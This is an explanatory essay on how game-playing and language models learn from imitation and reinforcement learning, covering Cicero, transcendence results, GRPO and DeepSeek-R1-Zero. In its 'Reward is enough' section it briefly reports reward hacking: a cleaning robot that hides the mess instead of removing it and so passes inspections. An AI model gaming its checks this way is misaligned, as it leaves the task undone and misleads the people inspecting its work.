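The developers then held a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and the people did not know which player was the program. The table shows some of the 43 participants who played at least five games, ranked by a rating that accounts for their opponents' strength. "High" and "Low" refer to the penalties used in training. BRBot trained against fixed imitations of human players.

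| Participant | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, but its advantage over DORA is clear. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like as an ally.

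Human data therefore served a different purpose in Diplomacy than in StarCraft II. AlphaStar needed it to find sensible strategies at all. DORA had found strong strategies without human data, but they relied on partners who behaved like DORA.

### Cicero and negotiation

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before every turn, and nothing binds them to what they promise. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (2022), describe Cicero, a program that also handles this part. It has two main components:

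- **Planning.** Cicero predicts what each player will do from the board and the conversations so far, then chooses its own action. As with Diplodocus, it learned to evaluate positions through self-play with a penalty for departing from human play.
- **Dialogue.** A language model, further trained on messages from about 40,000 human games, writes Cicero's messages. It receives the planned actions for Cicero and for the person it is writing to, and produces a message that fits them.

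Filters then remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or give away too much. Before filtering, experts judged 62% of messages from the language model alone to be consistent with the state of the game, compared with 87% from the full dialogue model, which links the dialogue to the board and the plan.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. That is strong human-level play, but not superhuman. It was also helped by negotiations that lasted only five minutes per turn and by opponents not being told that they were playing a program. Cicero sometimes contradicted its own plans, and it evaluated only a message's effect on the current turn, not the effect it could have on trust over the rest of the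 game.

### The "Reward is enough" hypothesis

Some researchers were more optimistic and concluded from the game results that RL produced narrow skills because games are narrow environments. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment could produce most or all of the abilities people associate with intelligence.

"Reward Is Enough" gives the example of an agent that gets a reward of +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might need to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually run a pebble-collecting company. The paper argues that Go already shows, on a small scale, how pursuing one goal can produce many skills. Earlier programmers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, whereas AlphaZero learned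 all of them by trying to win. By the same argument, an agent in a richer world would need to learn perception, language and social skills to maximise its reward.

The 50-choice example shows the main practical difficulty. The agent might find its first pebble by chance, but founding a company takes a long series of correct steps that may bring in no extra pebbles until the end. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that learning is impossible without intermediate feedback. Their hypothesis could therefore be true in principle but useless for building anything. Their evidence also comes from board games, Atari and robotic gripping, which they admit are far narrower than the natural world. Automatically generated game worlds are more varied but still leave out most of what people do.

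Herbert Roitblat objects in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the hypothesis is too vague to mean much, and that its proponents repeat it instead of supporting it with specific evidence. His objection is fair for the animal examples, since almost any ability can be described afterward as serving some reward. But the claim that a simple reward will produce abilities nobody asked for is a real prediction, though testing it would be very expensive.

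*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues against combining all of an agent's objectives into one number. Suppose one policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. Any weighted average gives the third policy 4 and at least one of the others 5 or more, so no choice of weights selects the compromise. A single reward equal to the lower of the two scores would select it, so the example is more a problem for weighted averages than for single rewards. The paper's argument about changing goals is stronger. An agent that has seen only the total cannot tell how much of it came from safety, so it has little information to help it adapt if its users later decide that safety should count for more.

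Reward hacking is a further problem. *Reward is enough* gives the example of a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, perhaps as judged by occasional human inspection. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) mentions a cleaning robot that hides the mess instead of removing it, and such a robot would pass many inspections. Maximising that reward would still take perception, planning and some understanding of people, as the hypothesis predicts, but the kitchen would not be clean. Silver and Sutton still find the hypothesis plausible, but they acknowledge that a single fixed reward does not seem to give users an AI they can direct to do whatever they want.

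## What imitation can and cannot reach

Imitation avoids most of the obstacles that limited self-play to games, because it learns from records and needs neither a reward function nor a simulator.

### Why predicting text gives breadth

A language model's training text contains contracts, recipes, proofs, programs and arguments about novels, and the same loss applies to all of it. A model needs some arithmetic to predict the last word of "the square root of 81 is nine", and knowing what a program does helps it predict the next line. Developers don't have to list these tasks, or even know that the data contain them. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model that OpenAI had not built to play chess. It reached a chess rating of 1755 against other programs on Lichess and solved 66.5% of a set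 of chess puzzles.

Text also supplies far more feedback than a reward does, because each token is a separate prediction with a known answer, while a win or a loss is a single number for a whole game. In the 50-choice task from the previous section, where a random policy almost never earns a reward, one written record of a successful attempt gives an imitator the right answer to every choice. Even a model limited to English text from before 1931 had 260 billion tokens to train on, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*.

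### Why a perfect imitator is only average

The drawback is that the known answer is whatever somebody wrote. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out what this implies for a model that imitates perfectly.

Suppose k demonstrators answer questions from the same pool, and demonstrator i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y|x). If each contributes equally to the data, answer y appears with frequency

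f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

The imitation loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies, as the 60:40 chess example showed. With unlimited data and a network that can fit anything, training therefore produces f̄ itself. Now let R(f) be the average reward of policy f. This is a sum of rewards weighted by probabilities, so averaging the demonstrators' probabilities also averages their rewards:

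R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

A perfect imitator of several players earns the average of their rewards, which cannot exceed the best player's. If three players have average rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the imitator gets 0.5. A bigger network or more games from the same players would not raise this, because the calculation already assumes perfect training.

If the model can tell who is writing, it can score above 0.5. Maia-2 plays stronger moves when given a higher rating, and a language model can pick up similar clues from the text so far. It can then copy the best demonstrator and score 0.7, but no higher. This derivation assumes that everyone answers the same questions equally often, and that the model picks its answers with exactly the probabilities it learned. One of these assumptions must fail for the model to score above every demonstrator, which Zhang and colleagues call transcendence.

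### Lower temperature as a majority vote

Developers often change those probabilities when the model is in use. They usually raise each one to the power 1/τ, where τ is called the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes, and as τ approaches 0 the model almost always gives its most probable answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that using a temperature near 0 amounts to taking a majority vote among the demonstrators.

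The vote helps when people make different mistakes, but not when most of them make the same one. If a position has one good move and three bad ones, and each player finds the good move 40% of the time and otherwise picks a bad one at random, the bad moves get 20% each and the good move wins. In the Two Knights position, 40% of the players also chose the better move, 5...Na5, but it lost the vote because the other 60% all made the same mistake, 5...Nxd5.

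| Temperature | Chance of the better move, independent errors | Chance of the better move, shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 12% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

In the first position, the model plays better than any of the players it learned from. Those players chose the good move more often than any other, though never in a majority of cases. In the second position, lowering the temperature removes the better move, and the model's average reward falls from about 0.43 to 0.37.

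Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence if and only if always giving the most common answer would beat the best demonstrator. This can work even with a single demonstrator, since a model trained on a player who knows the right moves but slips at random can learn to play without the slips.

### Chess models trained on weak players

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained three 50-million-parameter transformers on Lichess games, capping player ratings at 1000 for the first model, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. The training data contained moves and results as text, without board images or the rules of chess. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

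At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, they did not outperform the players they were trained on. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players at any temperature.

The gains were concentrated in a few positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by over 5 points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 30% of the time instead of 23%. These results fit the idea that weak players mostly make reasonable moves but lose through occasional blunders, which a vote can remove if different players blunder in different ways.

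Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its training data. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, players' choices were less varied in the data with the higher rating caps. A player rated 1000 may be much like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but most 1500 players share the mistakes that separate them from 2000 players. This explanation is plausible, though the evidence is thin. It rests on three models, and the diversity measure leaves out most middlegame positions. The measure also shows how varied the moves are, not whether players choose the best one most often.

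A rating of 1500 is also far below superhuman level. Voting can only select among moves that people already play, and Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

### Denoising, selection and generalisation

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the vote as one of three routes to transcendence and tests all three with simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about a fictional world. Each expert knew only some of the facts, and because the names were invented, the language models could not have seen the answers before.

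**Denoising** can make a model more accurate than the experts it imitates by, in effect, taking a majority vote among them. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts.

**Selection** works even when people outside a field share the same misconceptions, as long as experts write most of the text about that field. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On an equal mix of questions, each is right 60% of the time. If they write equal amounts about each field, a perfect imitator is also right 60% of the time. If each field's own expert writes 90% of the text about it, the imitator is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1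 × 0.3 = 84% of the time, with no change in temperature.

In their experiments, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 topics. With enough experts, the model answered almost perfectly, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy fell when experts wrote more about topics they did not know. Selection probably explains much of chatbots' breadth, since they can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky better than any one person who contributed to their training data.

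**Generalisation** covers questions that no single expert can answer. One expert might know that Mara was born in Orlen, and another that Tovik rules Orlen. The model has to combine these facts to say who rules Mara's birthplace. After training on 80,000 examples of such two-step facts, each known in full to some expert, a model with a billion parameters got 34% of the new combinations right. Shortcuts such as naming the most common person of the right type scored 20%. Varying the wording of the training text raised the model's score to 37%.

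Having the model write down the intermediate step raised accuracy to over 60%. Once the model has written "Orlen", two questions remain, each of which some expert in the data can answer, so the problem becomes one of selection. This result is relevant to later language models, which write out long chains of such steps before answering.

The results for denoising and selection are convincing, but both recover answers that someone already knew. Generalisation is the only one of the three that gives answers nobody in the data had, and its results are the weakest. All of the tests used short facts, and learning to run a company or design an experiment may work differently. Abreu and colleagues also note that their scheme leaves out "skill discovery", meaning abilities that none of the experts had.

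### Errors that build up over a long task

So far, each answer has counted separately, but in a long task an early mistake can also affect later steps. Records of good players mostly show positions that good players reach, so an imitator that makes a mistake may reach a position unlike any in its data, where its next move is less reliable.

Suppose an imitator makes a mistake on 1% of steps. If it recovers each time, a 50-step task contains 0.5 bad steps on average. If the first mistake spoils every later step, the average is about 11. In a 100-step task, the average is 1 with recovery and about 37 without it, so doubling the length more than triples the number of bad steps when the imitator cannot recover.

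In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a general limit of this kind. If the imitator errs with probability ε in the situations a demonstrator reaches, and each bad step adds at most 1 to the loss, the total loss over T steps is at most εT². The square appears because the first mistake can come at any of T steps and can spoil up to T steps. A year later, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed letting the imitator act, asking the demonstrator what they would have done in the situations it reached, and adding the answers to the data. The loss then grows only in proportion to T, provided the demonstrator can recover from a mistake with little added loss. But the demonstrator has to be available to answer, and the people who wrote a trillion words of existing text are not.

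Later work made the problem look less severe. In 2024 Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra measured how closely an imitator's probabilities match the demonstrator's over a whole rollout, instead of counting mistakes step by step. They showed that the amount of data an imitator needs does not have to grow with the length of the task, provided the total reward stays within a fixed range and the demonstrator's policy is no harder to learn for longer tasks. Chess meets the first condition because each game ends in one result, however many moves it takes. The quadratic formula therefore describes a worst case. Written text may also reduce the problem, since people record their mistakes and corrections as well as their successes.

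Imitation also goes wrong when the records omit the reasons for what people did. Genewein and colleagues list this problem among the possible obstacles to further progress. For example, a medical record might show that a doctor ordered an operation but leave out the scan that prompted it. A model trained on such records learns that patients who get operations are usually seriously ill. If it then recommends an operation, it may treat its own recommendation as evidence that the patient is seriously ill, although nobody has done a scan. Researchers call this error a self-delusion, and more records with the same omission would not fix it.

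### Learning from a chess engine

The averaging argument does not require human demonstrators. Ruoss and colleagues took the positions from 10 million human games on Lichess, but replaced the players' moves with evaluations by Stockfish 16. For each legal move in each position, the engine spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after that move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one machine over 24 years.

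A transformer with 270 million parameters then learned to predict the estimates. To play, it evaluates every legal move and picks the one it rates highest, without looking further ahead. This training method is distillation, which AlphaGo Zero also applied to its own search. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, explains that imitating a program that already plays well can be useful because such programs are often slow and need a lot of memory, while a trained network takes a fixed time to respond.

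In blitz games against people, the network reached a Lichess rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between programs, with these results:

| Program | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Stockfish's evaluations | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero's value network alone | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
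| Leela's value network alone | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

These networks played much better than the models of Zhang and colleagues. Both groups used games from Lichess, but Zhang and colleagues trained on the moves of weak players, while the other group trained on Stockfish's evaluation of every move. Size does not explain the difference, because even a network with 9 million parameters, less than a fifth as many as Zhang and colleagues used, was rated 2054 against other programs. The two sets of ratings are only roughly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of about 500 points. The limit on a model's skill therefore depends on how strong its teacher is and is not inherent to imitation.

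The student still finished about 400 points behind its teacher, and Ruoss and colleagues write that this kind of training is "unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle", meaning the engine. The rating of 2895 is also slightly generous, because Stockfish chose among the network's top five moves when all of them looked certain to win. The developers added this step because the network rated many moves as equally good in clearly won positions and could switch between plans without finishing the game. The longer a game went on, the more chances the network had to make a mistake.

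Better teachers are available for chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports a rating of 3652 for Stockfish on a computer chess list in April 2026, though on a different scale from the ratings above. But most other work had no equivalent of Stockfish when developers began training on human text. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that learning from demonstrations typically does not lead to strongly superhuman performance, because the demonstrator has to know roughly the best way to do the task. They thought that for many tasks, judging a result would be easier for people than producing it, which is an argument for using rewards.

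### Can a model trained on text say anything new?

Even without a better teacher, a model trained on text can sometimes state a truth that nobody has written down. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) connects this ability to facts that appear only once in the data. If 1,000 documents each state one fact, and 100 of those facts appear only once, then about 10% of further documents should state a new fact. A model whose probabilities match the world should therefore give about 10% of its probability to statements it has never seen.

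For arbitrary facts, such as the year a novel came out, nearly all the probability a model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones, which is one explanation of why language models make things up. Science has more structure, so some unseen statements are much more plausible than others. If a fraction γ of a model's plausible new statements is true, the model makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every error. That is one discovery per error at γ = 0.5 and one per nine errors at γ = 0.1.

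Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects. They scored the proposals against results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models whose training data contained more facts that appeared only once made more correct new proposals. This is evidence that imitation can go beyond the records it learns from, but someone still has to sort the discoveries from the errors. A new formula also fits into a scheme that chemists already had, so it doesn't amount to a new way of thinking about chemistry.

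### The abstraction barrier

It is harder to say whether such a model could invent the scheme itself. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the "abstraction barrier" and credit the hypothesis to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Current models learn from text, in which people have already turned their experience into concepts such as force and cause. Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot produce basic new concepts, because that takes an agent that experiences the world and can connect it to symbols. If he is right, a model might combine human concepts faster than any person but never add basic new ones.

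Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with no scientific knowledge from Newton's time or later. They think such a model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They present the barrier as an open question and suggest that interactive learning and RL might overcome it. New concepts would still need testing against the physical world, which would limit progress to the speed of experiments.

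Zahavy (2026) makes a related argument in *LLMs can't jump*, drawing on the history of general relativity. He accepts that language models are good at finding patterns in data and increasingly good at deducing consequences from assumptions. But Einstein had very little relevant data, and he could not have deduced his starting assumptions because they were the premises of the theory. Zahavy concludes that language models cannot make this kind of jump to new premises, and proposes that AI systems learn from physically realistic simulations.

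Some researchers have tried to test the idea by training models only on old texts. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that Michael Hla trained a model on data from before 1900 and described observations such as the photoelectric effect to it. The model mostly failed, but it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. *Introducing talkie*, which presents the pre-1931 model, asks whether such models could reach later discoveries. That model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, so later text had probably leaked into its data.

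In a smaller test, a 20-billion-parameter model had to identify which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence, in three historical episodes and two invented ones. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports 87% accuracy when the model could see the names involved, and about 50%, no better than guessing, when the researchers disguised them. Relativity was the exception, probably because the model recognised the formula. This suggests that the model was remembering the history of science and could not judge the explanations itself, although 60 trials per condition with one fairly small model are not enough to confirm it.

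The thought experiment is arguably unfair, because getting from pre-Newtonian science to general relativity took people more than two centuries, and no individual could have done it alone. In February 2026, Hassabis proposed a fairer test, which would train a model only on data up to 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The failures so far are also weak evidence about large models, since little text survives from before 1900 and the models trained on it are small.

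The claim that new concepts require experience is also open to dispute. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes how Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that were new to people and taught them to four top grandmasters. AlphaZero had no experience of the physical world, but it had exact rules and millions of games to learn from, so its concepts are better evidence for interactive learning than for imitation. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) discusses Max Planck, who introduced energy quanta in 1900 because classical physics could not account for measurements of the radiation from hot bodies. His example weakens the case for physical simulations, since he did not need to imagine a bodily sensation to fix the theory.

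Language models also do not always fall back on the familiar answer. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tested models on problems whose stated constraints ruled out the usual solution. Three of the models found the correct solution in 159 of 162 attempts. This is only part of a conceptual leap, because the researchers supplied the constraints and the form of the answer, whereas Planck and Einstein had to work out what was wrong with the existing theory.

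In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers this real conceptual progress because the system introduced small new abstractions, although it also drew heavily on ideas already in the literature. If he is right, the barrier is not absolute. But by then leading models also learned from RL, so the proof is poor evidence of what imitation could have achieved alone.

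## Starting reinforcement learning from an imitation-trained model

RL needs some successful attempts to learn from, as the 50-choice task illustrated. Imitation can supply them, though not reliably. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Wei explains that imitation is useful for getting the success rate above zero. After that, the model should learn from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from those of the people it copied.

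For language models, this process starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Many developers then train it on a smaller set of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In the RL stage, the model attempts problems, and a verifier (a program or model) checks each attempt and supplies the reward. The results depend heavily on the base model's coverage, the probability it gives to good solutions before RL begins.

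### What the starting success rate allows

Let π₀ be the starting model and y a complete answer to a question. A common objective for the RL stage is to maximise

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

E[r(y)] is the average reward over answers drawn from π. The rest is a penalty for moving away from π₀, like the ones that kept AlphaStar and Diplodocus close to human play. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

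KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The divergence is 0 when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π gives more probability to answers that were rare under π₀. The constant β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

This objective has an exact solution. Putting both terms under one average gives

J(π) = β · E[log(π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / π(y))]

Let Z be the sum of π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and let π*(y) be π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Substituting these in gives J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). A divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*:

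π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The best policy therefore takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. (The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.)

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the factor is exp(1/β) for every correct answer and 1 for every wrong one. A model that starts with success rate p ends up with

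p* = p·exp(1/β) / (p·exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

With 1/β = 10, the factor is about 22,026. A base success rate of 0.001 then rises to 22.03/(22.03 + 0.999), or about 0.96, while a base success rate of 10⁻⁹ rises only to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one correct answer in 45,000. Raising the second rate to 0.96 would add a penalty of about 1.96 for a reward of 0.96, so the optimum stays low.

That is the best policy in principle, but training can only reinforce answers that the model produces. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses n = 64, the number of answers per question in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes DeepSeek's mathematics model.

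| Base success rate | Success rate at the optimum (1/β = 10) | Chance of any success in 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.96% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 6.2% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.2% | 0.0064% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0022% | 0.0000064% |

If the imitation-trained model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, about one in 16 groups of 64 attempts contains a success, so RL can get started. If its success rate is one in a billion, only about one group in 16 million does. These figures assume a single problem and a fixed model. Practice on easier problems can raise the success rate on harder ones, so a problem that is out of reach at first may become learnable later.

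Sampling is often the tighter of these two limits. Developers can weaken or remove the penalty, but that doesn't help with a solution the model never samples. DeepSeek set β to 0.04 for its 2024 mathematics model but to only 0.001 for the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and during that training it replaced π₀ with the latest policy every 400 steps. At 1/β = 1,000, the formula would let even a success rate of 10⁻⁹ rise to nearly 1, though the comparison is loose because the algorithm also rescales rewards. Some developers now leave the penalty out. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does so to encourage exploration, and *Budget Internalization* (2026) also trains without it.

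### One update with GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which became a popular algorithm for this kind of training. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the language model itself, to estimate the expected reward. PPO uses this estimate to measure whether an attempt did better or worse than usual. GRPO removes the second network and compares several answers to the same question instead. In DeepSeek's tests on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse at its default setting but nearly caught up after tuning, so GRPO's main advantages are that it needs less memory and computation, and less tuning.

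For each question, GRPO does the following:

1. The current policy writes a group of G answers.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward rᵢ.
3. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).
4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

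*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) used groups of eight answers. If two of the eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

A toy policy shows the effect. Say it chooses between one right approach and one wrong one, and picks the right one 25% of the time. A single number θ, the logarithm of the odds, controls the choice. As θ increases, the log-probability of the right approach rises at a rate of 0.75 and that of the wrong approach falls at a rate of 0.25. Multiplying each answer's advantage by its rate and averaging over the group gives

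(2 × 1.73 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.58 × 0.25) / 8 ≈ 0.43

If θ rises by that amount, the chance of choosing the right approach goes from 25% to 34%. Three quarters of that increase in θ comes from the two successes, and the rest comes from making the failures less likely.

A real model's answer may contain thousands of tokens, and when only the final result is rewarded, they all get the same advantage. If a correct answer includes a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely too. Training needs many rollouts to distinguish the steps that help from those that don't. GRPO also limits how much one batch can change the policy. In *Budget Internalization*, for example, raising the probability of a token in a successful answer by more than 20% does not increase the training objective any further.

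If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The formula would divide zero by zero, so programs typically add a tiny constant to the denominator.) The group then provides no signal for changing the policy, even if some of the wrong answers were close. For a group of G answers with success rate p, the probability of this is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight answers, it is 10% at a success rate of 25%, but 99% at 0.1% and 92% at 99%.

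Developers therefore put some effort into finding problems that the model solves only some of the time. *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps only groups of attempts at a problem that include at least one right and one wrong answer. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes the same filter. Each training step used 1,568 problems with 16 attempts each, or about 25,000 in total.

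### How much information a reward carries

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. At success rate p, the average per rollout is

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a success-or-failure outcome is 1 bit when the probability of success p is 0.5, 0.81 bits when it is 0.25 and 0.011 bits when it is 0.001. A learner that almost always fails therefore gets almost no information from another failure.

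Imitation provides far more information per token than reinforcement learning. Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates how much each token of training text provides. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits if all are equally likely. A model that has already learned a good deal can predict most of what comes next, which leaves about 3 bits. Training on 10,000 tokens of text therefore provides about 30,000 bits. With reinforcement learning, a reasoning model of 2025 might write 10,000 tokens on a single problem and receive one bit. For a task that takes a million tokens, imitation provides about three million times as much information.

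Ord points out that these are upper limits, and a model may not absorb all the information it gets. A reward that gives partial credit can also carry more than one bit. Some bits are also more useful than others: much of the information in web text concerns things like the exact wording of a hasty comment, while it nearly always matters whether an attempt succeeded. The comparison is a good argument against learning everything from rewards, but a much weaker one against using rewards to improve a model that already knows a lot.

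### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025, was the first widely studied open demonstration of this approach. OpenAI had released o1, a reasoning model trained with RL, a few months earlier, but had not published its method in detail. DeepSeek applied RL directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning. Its developers suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model explored.

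Each prompt used a short template with instructions to write out the reasoning and then an answer. A program checked the final answers by comparing them with a reference solution or running the model's code on test cases. The model received rewards for correct answers and for marking off its reasoning in the required format. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and training ran for 10,400 steps.

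Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model also learned to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. It was given no examples of this behaviour during RL, and the reward did not directly score it. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

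The training produced about 5.3 million rollouts, so the correctness rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte. At Ord's 3 bits per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train the base model carried about 5.5 terabytes, over eight million times as much. The rewards are therefore very unlikely to have taught the model mathematics from scratch. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a similar explanation, that the base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could propose plausible solutions, and RL could then strengthen the good ones. The base model's training text also included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not add them on purpose. "Pure RL" is therefore a fair description of only the last stage of training, and researchers still disagree about whether that stage adds new abilities.

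R1-Zero did better than the average AIME contestant and about 80% of participants on the programming site Codeforces, which is well short of superhuman. It also mixed languages and was hard to read. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, which was a quicker way to make it readable than RL. The fine-tuned model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero (71.7% against 46.6% on one test), but its AIME score dropped to 59.0%, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. More RL recovered the mathematical skill. After this and fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, R1 reached 79.8% on AIME and 83.3% on the instruction test.

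### The growing share of RL in computing costs

In early 2025, RL added little to the compute used to train a model. R1-Zero's RL stage took 101,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives a reported 2.8 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3, so RL added less than 4% to that total.

The share has since grown, though few developers publish enough to measure it. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives a detailed account for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The final training stages of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, mostly RL, took 97,000 GPU-hours, equal to about 9% of the 1.12 million used to train its base model. Generating rollouts accounted for 87% of the energy in those stages. The chips that updated the model spent about three quarters of their time waiting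 for new rollouts.

Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for its larger MiMo-V2.6 model, nearly nine times the cost for R1 based on DeepSeek's figures. The model's score on a software engineering test rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during that stage. *MiMo-V2.6* does not compare the cost of RL with that of pretraining, the imitation stage that produces the base model. If pretraining cost as much per token and per active parameter as it did for DeepSeek-V3, it would have cost about $13 million, roughly five times as much as RL. This estimate is rough because hardware and methods changed between the two models.

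Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used more computing power for RL on its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the base model. The post concludes that the same is now true of leading labs in general, but one specialised coding model is not enough to show that. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from later training alone. This supports the trend towards more training after pretraining, but doesn't show what share of computing power it used. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the public data on scaling up RL "thin".

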